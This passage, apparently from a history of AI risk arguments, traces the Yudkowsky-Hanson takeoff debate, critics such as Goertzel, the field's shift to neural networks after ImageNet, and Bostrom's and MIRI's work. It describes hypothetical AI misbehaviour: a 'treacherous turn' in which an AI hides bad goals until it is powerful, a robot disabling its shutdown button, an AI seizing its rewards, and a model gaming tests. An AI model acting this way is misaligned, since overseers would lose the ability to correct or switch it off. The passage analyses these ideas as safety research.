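Here *k* is a constant and *a* measures how strongly ability speeds up further progress. If *a* is below 1, percentage growth slows. If *a* is exactly 1, ability grows by a steady percentage, as economies often do. If *a* is above 1, ability would reach infinity within a finite time if nothing stopped it. Yudkowsky thought an AI working on its own design would probably either stall or take off, and was unlikely to land in the narrow range between, where growth is steady and people can manage it.

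Hanson replied that history was a better guide than an untested theory about minds. He argued that growth had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, but no single farm or factory had taken over the world, because innovations were numerous and spread between groups. He expected AI to depend on many small improvements and much accumulated knowledge, most of which competing teams would buy, copy or share. The economy might then grow very fast without any one machine getting far ahead.

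Yudkowsky imagined a small team discovering a few deep principles and building a mind from them. Hanson admired Cyc, a project that had spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand, and thought that people might well copy human brains into computers before they understood intelligence. Neither was describing a large network trained on text. If ability depends on a few principles, an AI might leap ahead overnight by finding another. But if it depends on months of training in expensive data centres, an AI trying to improve itself has to find the computers and wait, although it may still speed up the research. Hanson overrated hand-entered knowledge, but his expectation that AI would need an enormous amount of content has held up better than Yudkowsky's that a small team would need only a few insights.

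### Which premises depend on the machine

The argument for worrying about AI had five main premises. The table shows what kind of machine early writers had in mind for each premise and whether the premise depends on that kind of machine.

| Premise | Machine in the early texts | Does it depend on that machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Goals are independent of intelligence | Any system that pursues a goal | No, but the method affects which goals a system gets |
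| Most goals reward gaining power | A planner with lasting goals | It needs planning and lasting goals, not hand-written code |
| Human values are complex | An AI that people must program or teach | No, but complexity matters less if the AI learns values well |
| An AI rewrites itself | A program that understands its own design | Yes, unless it improves AI by designing or training a successor |
| Mistakes cannot be corrected afterwards | An AI that becomes powerful within weeks or hours | It needs a fast takeoff, or an AI that hides its goals until it is powerful |

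The claim that goals and intelligence are independent means only that a very intelligent system could want almost anything. To argue that such a system would be dangerous, people often added that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to care about humans. Whether that matters depends on how closely building an AI resembles a random pick. Training on human writing is not a random pick, but Hibbard's smile-maximiser would not have been one either, and Yudkowsky still expected it to go wrong.

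In a 2009 essay, *Value Is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. It might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever. The complexity of values is a severe problem if people have to write their values down, because they have to think of boredom and everything else like it. This is the value specification problem, which is to produce an explicit function that scores outcomes as people would. If the AI learns from people instead, it may pick up boredom without anyone mentioning it. But an AI can learn what people value without adopting it as its own goal, which is why Yudkowsky had separated acquisition from structure in 2001.

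An estimate of AI risk can change a lot even if only one of its premises depends on how AI is built. Suppose someone in 2008 thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50% after a fast takeoff and 10% after a slow one. She thinks a fast takeoff is 80% likely if people design AI from a few deep principles, but only 30% likely if they train it in large data centres. Her estimate is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% for designed AI and 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22% for trained AI. If she expected designed AI and it turns out to be trained, she should nearly halve her estimate, even though the rest of her argument applies equally to both. She would have no such reason to change it if she thought slow and fast takeoffs were equally dangerous.

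### What Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks and symbolic AI

Yudkowsky had been sceptical of both main approaches to AI for years. In a mailing list message, *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) described classical AI as the idea that computers think by manipulating meaningful symbols, and connectionism (an older name for the neural network approach) as the idea that nobody can explicitly program intelligence. The design he favoured a few years later is close to a cognitive architecture and fits neither description. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divides a mind into many specialised, interdependent processes, arranged in five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

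By 2006 safety had become one of Yudkowsky's main reasons for rejecting other people's methods. In his chapter on global risk, he wrote that neural networks were opaque, that nobody could easily make them less so, and that their developers had not been thinking about Friendly AI. He also complained that evolutionary programming, which produces programs by random variation and selection, might yield code that did what its developers asked in tests and something else as well. He thought a Friendly AI had to rewrite itself many times while keeping exactly the same goal, and that the most powerful techniques of the day were basically incompatible with that.

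His fullest statement about the two approaches is the essay "Logical or Connectionist AI?", which he published on 17 November 2008. He complained that people outside AI often asked him whether he built neural networks or expert systems like MYCIN, as if there were nothing else. According to the summary in MinibearRex's 2012 repost of the essay, he answered that the two are just different designs out of many possible ones.

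Yudkowsky did not expect symbolic AI ever to produce general intelligence, and wrote that even a computer as big as the moon would make no difference. He thought logic was good for checking that a conclusion follows from its premises, but that researchers had misused it by giving symbols suggestive English names and assuming that the program therefore understood them.

He was more guarded about neural networks, though no more hopeful. He thought they involved deeper mathematics than symbolic AI, and explained with some admiration how backpropagation, the standard method for training them, calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. He called them more analysable than a logic program in some ways, because more of the real work happens inside the computer and less in the head of the person typing in the symbols. But he wrote that they had also been failing to produce real AI for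 thirty years, and mocked people who still presented them as a revolutionary idea. He added that this failure did not by itself support any particular conclusion. In a comment below the essay, he called himself "no fan of neurons".

Yudkowsky's essay mainly criticized a bad argument for neural networks, which was that logical systems are designed from the top down and have failed, so people should try something that isn't designed that way. He replied that people cannot learn what will work from thousands of failures. He gave Bayesian networks, which represent how probabilities depend on one another, as an example of a method that does not fit on a line between logic and neural networks. Like neural networks, they can learn from data and work in parallel, but people can also prove from the laws of probability that they are correct. He wanted a method whose designers understood why it produced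 intelligence and could show that it would keep its goals as it improved itself.

So he underestimated neural networks, but not because he believed in symbolic AI. His earlier reasons support different conclusions about what this mistake implies for the danger from AI. If the successful method is opaque and unsuited to keeping a goal stable, its success increases the danger. But if an opaque network is also unable to rewrite itself skilfully, its success makes the sudden takeoff he feared less likely, as he had recognised in 2001.

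### Goertzel and other builders of whole minds

People trying to build AGI had the most direct reason to respond to the Singularity Institute, since its arguments implied that their success would probably kill everyone. Ben Goertzel led OpenCog, a cognitive architecture that the institute had helped fund in 2008. He had also held the title of director of research at the institute. When he wrote about his work on his blog, commenters said they hoped it would fail, and one compared building AGI without being completely sure it was safe to committing the Holocaust.

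Goertzel (2010) published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* on 29 October 2010, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also carried the essay. The "Scary Idea" was the Singularity Institute's claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI might do so, but denied that anyone had shown it to be likely. He said he had found no clear statement of the argument, so he put one together himself from four premises.

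The first premise was that a random mind would probably not be friendly to people. Goertzel found this plausible but unproven, because great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. The second was that human values are so fragile that an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them. He doubted this, since human values differ from place to place and have changed greatly over time without collapsing. The third was that a fast takeoff was fairly likely. He thought one was possible, but only after an AI had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. The fourth was that a takeoff would almost certainly end badly unless someone had proved the AI friendly. He said that nobody yet knew enough to estimate this, and that experiments with early systems would help.

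He also thought the institute was asking for an impossible proof. A proof about an AI in the real world would depend on the current understanding of physics and on a precise definition of "friendly", which nobody has. He thought any intelligent AI that could run on affordable computers would probably be somewhat unpredictable. People mostly understand their values through practice and empathy rather than definitions, so he expected an AI to learn them best by interacting with people, a method that offers no guarantees.

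Goertzel proposed building early systems such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and video game characters, studying how ethically they behaved, and developing a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. Much of the disagreement over this approach depended on takeoff speed. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from weak systems and correct their mistakes, so demanding proof of safety in advance causes deaths by delaying cures for diseases. If a weak system can become superhuman within hours, people may be unable to recover from the first experiment that goes wrong.

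Goertzel was right that showing something is possible does not show that it is likely. But he could not estimate the odds of a fast takeoff either, and a developer who might kill everyone needs a better reason to proceed than the lack of a rigorous argument against it. He worried more about malicious people using early AGI for destruction than about AGI acting on its own. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with a list of points that Goertzel and the institute's director agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course in general.

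Other builders objected to the demand for proof. Pei Wang, who was developing a general-purpose reasoning system, compared it to asking parents to prove, before they have a child, that the child will be ethical. He argued that an adaptive AI depends on its experience as well as its design, so people would have to educate it to be friendly. J. Storrs Hall compared the demand to requiring proof from a baby's DNA that the baby would never sin. Richard Loosemore thought safety research was absolutely essential, and that a fast takeoff was nearly certain if people built the AI well. But he thought making AI friendly was not difficult, and that the institute considered it impossible only because of its fixation on techniques that made friendliness impossible.

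None of these objections depended on AI having hand-written rules. People building designed minds expected their systems to learn a great deal, and Wang and Goertzel thought an AI would acquire its values by learning. The success of deep learning therefore counted against their designs but did not refute what they said about safety.

### What researchers told Alexander Kruel

The opinions of Wang, Hall and Loosemore come from interviews by Alexander Kruel, a member of LessWrong, a forum where the Singularity Institute's ideas were discussed by many people who took it seriously. In 2011 and 2012, he emailed AI researchers and experts in related subjects. *Interview series on risks from AI* lists the people who replied, including Nils Nilsson, a founder of the field, and John Laird, who helped create the cognitive architecture Soar. It also includes the email, in which Kruel said he was not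 a journalist and was asking on behalf of a community blog.

AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) counts 37 interviews. Twenty people gave the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI about as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The median dates were 2025, 2035 and 2070. Most respondents thought it implausible that such AI would cause human extinction. Kruel had asked for the probability of extinction given "badly done" AI, meaning AI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe. Among the replies AI Impacts reproduces, Brandon Rohrer said less than 1%, Tim Finin said 0.1%, and Pat Hayes said zero, because "the whole idea is ludicrous".

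Several of these people dismissed the danger partly because they thought AI was far off, but the group also had other reasons. David Plaisted said the problems of AI seemed too difficult for him to worry yet. William Uther thought of AI as a tool without motives of its own, and pointed out that people can build in an off switch. Hayes said a superintelligent machine might have no feelings about anyone and no ambition unless someone deliberately gave it some. He imagined an unworldly scholar that just answers questions. Peter Bentley gave almost the opposite reason, that any truly intelligent machine would be friendly.

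Hayes and Bentley both saw no danger, but Hayes accepted something close to the premise that goals are independent of intelligence, while Bentley rejected it. Hayes and Omohundro disagreed about whether a machine with an innocent task would seek power to carry it out. Hayes did not need to answer that question for a machine that only replies to queries, but his reassurance would not apply to one that acts in the world on its own.

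Nilsson thought a fast takeoff was plausible but extinction very unlikely. He gave a 50% chance that human-level AI would become vastly superhuman within days and a 90% chance that it would within five years, but only a 0.01% chance of extinction from badly done AI during the century. He still thought that people should be more aware of AI risk, and that work on it should expand as AGI came closer. He also singled out the work of Andrew Ng, Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Hawkins on learning systems modelled on the brain, which he thought was on the right track.

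The interviews are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Kruel had no fixed rule for choosing people, many of those he asked declined, and the wording of the questions changed over time. AI Impacts classified 27 of the participants and found that 10 worked on AGI and 13 on other kinds of AI, so AGI researchers were heavily overrepresented. The question also mentioned self-modification and proofs of safety, and some respondents were clearly reacting to those ideas rather than to the possibility that AI might be dangerous in some other way. But the interviews record what named people thought just before deep learning became dominant, which makes it possible to check whether they later changed their minds.

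Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, was the clearest exception to the general lack of concern. He told Kruel that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered disease. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said nobody had a good estimate. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and at the end of 2011 he predicted that within eight years an early version would have basic vision, language and movement, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. Legg also thought that abstract analysis of the danger would remain very shaky until people understood how such an AI would work. He thought serious study of the risks would stay on the fringe until researchers expected human-level AI within their lifetimes.

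## How AI researchers moved to neural networks

When Alexander Kruel emailed AI researchers in 2011 and 2012, most of the field used methods other than neural networks. By 2017 neural networks were the standard method in computer vision, speech recognition and machine translation. This switch is a useful comparison for opinion about risk because it happened in the same field and partly among the same people, but concerned a question that experiments could answer. Researchers had argued about neural networks once before, in the 1960s, and that argument went very differently.

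### The dispute over perceptrons

Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) reconstructed the earlier dispute, partly from interviews with people on both sides. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the weights on its inputs. The simplest version adds up its weighted inputs and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who favoured symbolic AI, published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what this simple version could not do.

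No single-layer perceptron can output "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on and "no" otherwise. To see why, call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. When both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the output should be "no", so *t* must be at least 0. When only one input is on, the output should be "yes", so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron also outputs "yes" when both inputs are on. Adding a second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third outputs "yes" if the first fires and the second doesn't.

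Rosenblatt and his colleagues knew about these limits and were already studying machines with more layers, but they had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert wrote very little about such machines. Their "intuitive judgement" was that extending the perceptron to many layers would be "sterile", though they called testing this judgement an important research problem. David Block, who worked with Rosenblatt, replied that they had mistaken a temporary step for the final design. Both sides therefore accepted the proofs but disagreed about whether adding layers would lead anywhere, which nobody could test with the methods and computers of the time.

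By 1969 few people were left to defend Rosenblatt's side. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had taken its learning method into engineering, where it worked well on antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had given up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966 and moved to robotics within symbolic AI. Nils Nilsson, who later told Kruel that Geoffrey Hinton's work was on the right track, belonged to that group. Rosenblatt's main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, made grants of about $40,000 or $50,000. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could spend millions but had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt went on building perceptrons until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

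Olazaran belongs to a school of sociology which holds that one side's technical superiority results from the settlement of a dispute and so cannot cause it. In a later article, Olazaran argued that the official history, in which researchers had to abandon neural networks, was itself a product of symbolic AI's rise. This is convincing about 1969, since researchers left neural networks at least as much for lack of money and allies as for lack of good arguments. It is less convincing about the revival, because in 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers, which Minsky and Papert had doubted. Social resistance still mattered, because Paul Werbos had worked out a similar method in the 1970s but found little support for applying it to neural networks.

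Widrow heard about the revival and went to a conference at Snowbird, Utah, in 1986. Nobody recognised him until a speaker mentioned his work from 1963 and he raised his hand. Minsky remained sceptical, and in 1988 he and Papert wrote that there had been "little clear-cut change in the conceptual basis of the field".

### Who worked on neural networks before they were respectable

Michael Rappa and Koenraad Debackere surveyed the revived field in 1990. They identified more than 3,000 people who had published on neural networks in 1988 and 1989, and sent a questionnaire to the 2,037 whose addresses they could find, in 35 countries. They received 720 replies, a response rate of 38.4%. In *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (1991), they classed the earliest quarter of entrants as pioneers, which in practice meant those who had started before about 1984, and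 compared 95 pioneers in universities with 282 academics who had started later.

Nearly 70% of the pioneers were students when they started, compared with about 54% of the later academics. The student pioneers were 24 on average. Those who already had their degrees averaged 34, with eight years of professional experience. By contrast, the geologists who accepted early that continents move were mostly senior people with little to lose.

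Rappa and Debackere suggest that students can take risks because they have no reputation to protect and don't yet have to worry about winning grants. If so, backing an unpopular idea may be least risky professionally at the start and end of a career, which would reconcile the findings on students and geologists. But the survey could only reach people who were still publishing in 1988. It would have missed someone who left for robotics in 1966, as well as someone who took up perceptrons at 45 in 1960 and had probably retired by then. Rappa and Debackere acknowledge that retirement could account for some of the difference.

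The respondents also rated their reasons for entering the field on a scale of 1 to 7. Pioneers gave more weight than later entrants to the intellectual appeal of neural networks, and less to the opinions of leading researchers, the successes of others, the prospect of recognition and the availability of funding. People who had started as students gave similar ratings to those who hadn't, except that they cared less about research funding.

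When asked how long they would stay in the field if progress continued at its current rate, pioneers typically said more than ten years, while later entrants said two to five. Later entrants were also more likely to say that outside events, such as falling interest among their colleagues, might make them leave. Rappa and Debackere (1995), in *An Analysis of Entry and Persistence Among Scientists in an Emerging Field*, found that the contrast between early and late entrants remained after they controlled for cohort and experience.

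Some of this may be flattering hindsight, since people whose unpopular choice succeeded will probably remember making it for love of the subject. Their stubbornness isn't evidence of good judgement, because the pioneers of methods that failed might have given the same answers, but nobody surveys them. For the same reason, it is hard to infer from the persistence of the first AI risk researchers that they were right, or that they were dogmatic.

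Most of the people who joined the neural network revival in the 1980s probably came from outside symbolic AI. Olazaran reports that 34% of respondents originally came from electrical engineering and 19% from the physical sciences. Fewer came from the fields where symbolic AI was based, with 18% from computer science and only 5% from psychology and cognitive science. Some symbolic researchers did switch, after struggling to model certain kinds of thinking with rules.

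Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, used citations to trace the rivalry between neural network and symbolic AI researchers. They gathered 106,278 publications that used terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning", and 65,522 that used terms such as "expert system" and "theorem prover". For each period, they compared how many publications from each collection other researchers cited. They describe how the symbolic camp mocked and ostracised neural network researchers for decades, before those researchers revived an older idea of learning machines using more data and computing power.

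They also mapped the 100 authors whom papers about "artificial intelligence" cited most, linking authors who often appeared in the same reference lists. The map split into two tight clusters. When two groups are this separate, one can overtake the other in citations just by growing faster, without anybody changing sides. The comparison also leaves out the methods that deep learning displaced most directly. By the 2000s the leading approach in machine learning used statistical techniques that were neither symbolic nor neural, such as support vector machines, which look for the best boundary between two classes of examples. Researchers understood the mathematics of these techniques much better than that of neural networks.

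### The ImageNet result

In 1988 DARPA (formerly ARPA) announced a new programme of neural network research. Its deputy director of research, Fields, called the programme a gamble. He said people believed that large networks would do well on large problems, even though small networks had done only modestly on small ones, but that the theory was not good enough to support this belief. For the next two decades researchers lacked the labelled data and fast computers they needed to test the idea properly.

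The data came from ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that people have labelled by content. From 2010 its creators held a yearly contest using it. In 2012 each team received about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog, to train its program. The program then labelled 100,000 new photographs whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. It could make five guesses for each, and the organisers counted an error if all five were wrong.

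The winning program in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, and the 2011 winner had 25.8%. Like most of their competitors, these programs measured edges, colours and textures in ways people had designed, then used a statistical method to classify the photographs from those measurements. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that learned from the photographs which features to look for. It had about 60 million weights and took five or six days to train on two graphics cards. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. The entry used extra training images, but a version without them still had an error rate of 16.4%.

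The vast majority of teams in the 2013 contest used deep networks. The winning error rate fell to 11.7% that year, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. A person who had practised the task got about 5% of the photographs wrong.

*Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) used a language model to classify the methods in paper abstracts and measure how quickly the rest of computer vision switched to deep networks. The share of papers using hand-designed features fell from 45% in 2010 to 1% in 2019, while the share using deep networks rose from zero to about 79%.

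The share of papers using hand-designed features fell from 45% in 2010 to 1% in 2019, and newcomers alone could not have caused that drop. Suppose the field grew so much that veterans wrote only a quarter of the papers in 2019, and that no newcomer used hand-designed features. If the veterans had kept working as they did in 2010, about 11% of papers (a quarter of 45%) would still have used them. For the share to reach 1%, nearly all the veterans who used hand-designed features must have switched methods or stopped publishing.

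Speech researchers had begun to switch before the ImageNet result. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft used a deep network to cut the share of words that a program got wrong in recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. Language researchers switched after vision researchers did. In the papers that Ustyuzhanin and colleagues examined, the share of recurrent networks, which process text one word after another, peaked at 43% in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022. By then the transformer, the kind of network used in today's large language models, had risen from nothing to 47%. Language researchers had adopted recurrent networks and largely dropped them within ten years, which suggests that they chose whichever method scored best.

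### Established researchers who switched

Some leading researchers doubted that the ImageNet result meant much. At the contest's workshop in October 2012, people argued about whether success at naming the main thing in a photograph would carry over to the harder task of finding every object in it. Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, who had spent decades on other approaches to vision, was one of the doubters. He found PASCAL VOC, an older contest that was the accepted test of the harder task, more convincing. Malik then helped to test a deep network on it. Girshick, Donahue, Darrell and Malik's *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2014) reported a score of 53.3 out of 100, more than 30% better than the previous best result.

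Andrew Zisserman of the University of Oxford had helped organise PASCAL VOC. His group entered the 2012 ImageNet contest with hand-designed features and had an error rate of 27.0%, far behind AlexNet. Two years later, he and Karen Simonyan entered their own deep network, which came second with an error rate of 7.3%.

Philipp Koehn was a leading developer of phrase-based machine translation, which assembles a translation from short phrases according to how often people have translated them that way. At the field's annual contest in 2016, neural systems from the University of Edinburgh won or tied for first among comparable entries in most of the language directions they entered. Koehn took up the neural method but kept testing it against the old one. In 2017 he and Rebecca Knowles reported that neural translation still did worse than phrase-based translation when it had little text to learn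 from, or when the subject differed from those in its training text. He later wrote a textbook on neural translation.

Malik, Zisserman and Koehn all changed their methods after seeing results on tests they already took seriously. They did not have to accept any theory about the brain or the future of AI. Switching also made their own programs work better. However, the cases of a few famous researchers can't show how a typical veteran behaved.

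Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. On average, they had been active for over a decade when deep learning took off. Bao and colleagues measured how far each researcher changed direction by comparing the text of that researcher's new and earlier papers on a scale from 0 to 100.

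Most researchers moved a moderate distance from their earlier work. Those who had been more successful, or who belonged to long-established teams, adapted more slowly. Researchers who stayed closer to their old subjects published more papers, but after 2012 those papers had less influence. Other things being equal, new work that was 10 points more similar to a researcher's earlier work tended to rank about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations, which is a small difference for any one person.

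Bao and colleagues compare this with the biomedical subfields that outsiders entered after a star scientist died. In machine learning the stars were still alive, but their expertise had lost some of its value, which gave less established people a similar opening. On Bao and colleagues' measure, a researcher could move far from earlier work without using neural networks. Researchers who stopped publishing at these conferences also drop out of the later comparisons, so the people who refused most firmly to adapt may be missing.

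Researchers also moved into AI from other fields. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) reports that mid-career scientists were more likely to make this move than either the least or the most established. Like the outsiders in biomedicine, many of those who changed the field were experienced but not leading figures.

The change in method thus came partly from newcomers, who enlarged the field and gained influence in it. But it was too fast and too widespread for Planck's principle to explain. Many people who had built their careers on other methods learned to use neural networks within about five years, much as geologists had accepted plate tectonics in the 1960s.

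### Doubts about scaling

Researchers can use neural networks without believing that they will lead to general intelligence. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 experienced researchers prepared it between summer 2024 and spring 2025, drawing on a survey of 475 others. About two thirds of the respondents worked in universities. Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence.

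Even after deep learning had won every major contest in vision and language, most of the large group of researchers surveyed did not share the forecast of some of its developers that it would be enough for general intelligence. These researchers had not necessarily resisted deep learning, since someone can train neural networks every day and still think that general intelligence requires something else. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how many researchers had not adopted the method.

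Models have improved a great deal since the survey, but that does not settle whether the 76% were wrong. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the recent growth in models' abilities had come from better algorithms. A respondent in that group could fairly say that the methods of early 2025, run on more computers, would not have produced the models of late 2026. Others could reply that the newer models are still large neural networks, trained in broadly the same way. The survey question did not define how much a method could change and still count as current, or what would count as general intelligence, so each side can fit the results of 2026 to its answer.

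### Whether danger has a benchmark

The ImageNet contest fixed its data and scoring before anyone knew who would win, and rivals accepted those rules by entering. A team that ignored the outcome would publicly lose again the following year. Malik could say what further result would matter to him, and researchers achieved it within about a year.

AI risk had no such contest in 2025. The AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety, chaired by Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, still listed as an open research question what early signs might warn that AI systems are escaping human control. AAAI (2025) also gives a historical reason for the gap. After several periods in which the field promised too much and lost its funding and reputation, AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future and left that to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. A habit of trusting only measured results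 helps researchers change methods quickly when a contest produces a clear winner, but it gives them less practice in judging arguments about machines that don't exist yet.

Researchers can test for some of the behaviour predicted in arguments for AI risk, such as deceiving users or resisting being switched off. Seeing this behaviour in a test is evidence of a problem. But a model that doesn't show it could be safe, or could have recognised the test and behaved accordingly, and people who disagree about risk will disagree about which is likelier. Recognising the test would not have helped a program in the ImageNet contest, because the only way to score well was to label the photographs correctly.

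Researchers would also have to agree on how scores on a benchmark for danger relate to catastrophe. Otherwise, two researchers can accept every measurement of today's models and still disagree about what more capable ones will do, as Block and Minsky did about perceptrons with more layers. Their disagreement lasted until someone successfully trained such a network, seventeen years after Minsky and Papert's book. In the meantime, the error delayed the field and led to Rosenblatt losing his funding. People who think AI could cause extinction believe it is too dangerous to settle the question by waiting to see what happens.

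## The first responses to deep learning, 2012 to 2017

People who already worried about AI risk had no contest like ImageNet to test their views, but they could see neural networks outperforming other methods in other areas of AI. Between 2012 and 2017, they had to decide whether to keep studying advanced AI in general or to study the kind that companies were starting to build.

### Bostrom's "Superintelligence"

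The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, two years after AlexNet. He considered several ways in which something far more intelligent than people could come about: AI, copying a human brain into a computer, improving human brains biologically, connecting them to computers, and organising people better.

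Bostrom thought the ability to learn would have to be part of the core design of any general AI, and he did not assume that people would write its knowledge by hand. He described neural networks as one of several methods that researchers had come to see as different approximations to the same ideal of statistical reasoning. If that is right, the choice between them affects efficiency but matters less to what an extremely capable system would eventually do, which is the subject of most of the book.

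Bostrom worried in particular about "neuromorphic" AI, which copies some of the brain's methods without anyone fully understanding them. He thought it might be less safe than either a faithful copy of a brain or an AI designed from scratch. Today's language models resemble brains only loosely, but their developers also built them without understanding how they work.

On the speed of takeoff, Bostrom proposed this formula:

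rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's formula, an AI's rate of improvement is optimisation power, the amount of skilled effort going into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard it is to improve. If a team supplies 10 units of effort and recalcitrance is 5, the AI improves by 2 units a year. If the AI then becomes good enough to add 90 units of effort itself, it improves by 20 units a year. But if the easy improvements have run out and recalcitrance has risen to 50, it still improves by only 2. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting decades was unlikely. The formula applies to any AI, but recalcitrance is probably higher for one that needs a new data centre for each big improvement.

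The arguments that depend most on how people build AI are about giving it values. Bostrom pointed out that no programming language has a built-in term for happiness. A programmer who wanted an AI to make people happy would have to define happiness in other terms, and define those in turn, down to mathematical operations and locations in memory. A rough definition could be disastrous. An AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. It might well understand that its programmers hadn't meant this, but its goal would still be to make people smile.

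Deep learning has weakened the first part of this argument, since a language model can use the concept of happiness competently even though nobody defined it. The distinction between understanding a goal and having it still matters. Bostrom also warned that an AI may be too simple to understand human values at first, and that by the time it understands them, it may be capable enough to stop people changing its goals. Language models have turned out better than this in one respect, because they learned a great deal about human values while they were still weak enough for developers to retrain them.

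Bostrom discussed training an AI with rewards, but expected a sufficiently capable system to seize control of the rewards. He was more hopeful about making an AI uncertain of its goal and letting it learn what people value. Suppose such an AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the owners of a wood want it cleared and a 40% chance that they want to keep the trees. Clearing the wood scores 10 in the first case and −100 in the second, so the expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34. Asking first scores 8 either way, so the AI asks. The unsolved problem was how to specify what should count as evidence about people's values.

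Another of his arguments applies to trained systems at least as well as to programmed ones. In what he called a "treacherous turn", an AI with bad goals behaves well while it is weak and acts on its real goals once nobody can stop it. It behaves well at first because people would otherwise change it or switch it off. Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of safety. If a safe AI always passes a test and a treacherous one passes 95% of the time, someone who is 20% sure that the AI is treacherous before the test should be about 19% sure after it passes. Reading the AI's goals directly would avoid the problem, but that is much harder with a neural network than with ACT-R.

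### MIRI's research on idealised agents

In December 2014, MIRI published its first technical research agenda, written by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director the following year. They set out problems about how an ideal reasoner should behave, such as how it should make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. They also asked how such a reasoner could trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and how people could make it accept correction.

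In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong studied how to build an AI that would accept correction from its designers. For example, if a factory robot expects to score 100 by continuing to make parts and 1 by shutting down when somebody presses its shutdown button, it has a reason to disable the button. If its designers raise the score for shutting down to 200, it has a reason to press the button itself. Armstrong had suggested adjusting the score for shutting down so that the two options are always equal, which would mean adding 99 points to the original score of 1. The robot then has no reason to disable the button or press it, but it also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks, or to put one on any new robot it builds. Soares and his colleagues concluded that nobody yet had a satisfactory solution.

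This work assumed that an AI has an explicit goal to which its designer can add 99 points. A neural network has no explicit goal that its developers can correct in this way, but a trained system could still resist being switched off for the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot.

Soares defended this kind of work in 2015 by comparing it to chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation. No real computer could do that, and no machine beat the world champion until Deep Blue did in 1997. But Shannon had made clear what the machine was supposed to compute. Soares thought that nobody could write a program that would reliably do good, even given an infinitely fast computer, and that this showed a lack of understanding rather than a lack of hardware.

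In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published MIRI's best-known result of this kind, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Imaginary traders buy and sell bets on each claim, and the prices serve as probabilities. The method sets prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For a digit of pi too far along to compute in time, it learns to give each of the ten possibilities about a 10% chance. The method is far too slow for practical use.

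MIRI's theory was meant to be general, but it would reduce the danger only if the people building advanced AI could put it into practice. In the chess comparison, Shannon's idealised search helped Deep Blue's designers because they used a practical version of it. Developers of neural networks, however, did not need a theory of ideal reasoning to make their systems more capable, and had no obvious way to apply one to a system they had already trained.

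### MIRI's machine learning agenda and the turn to advocacy

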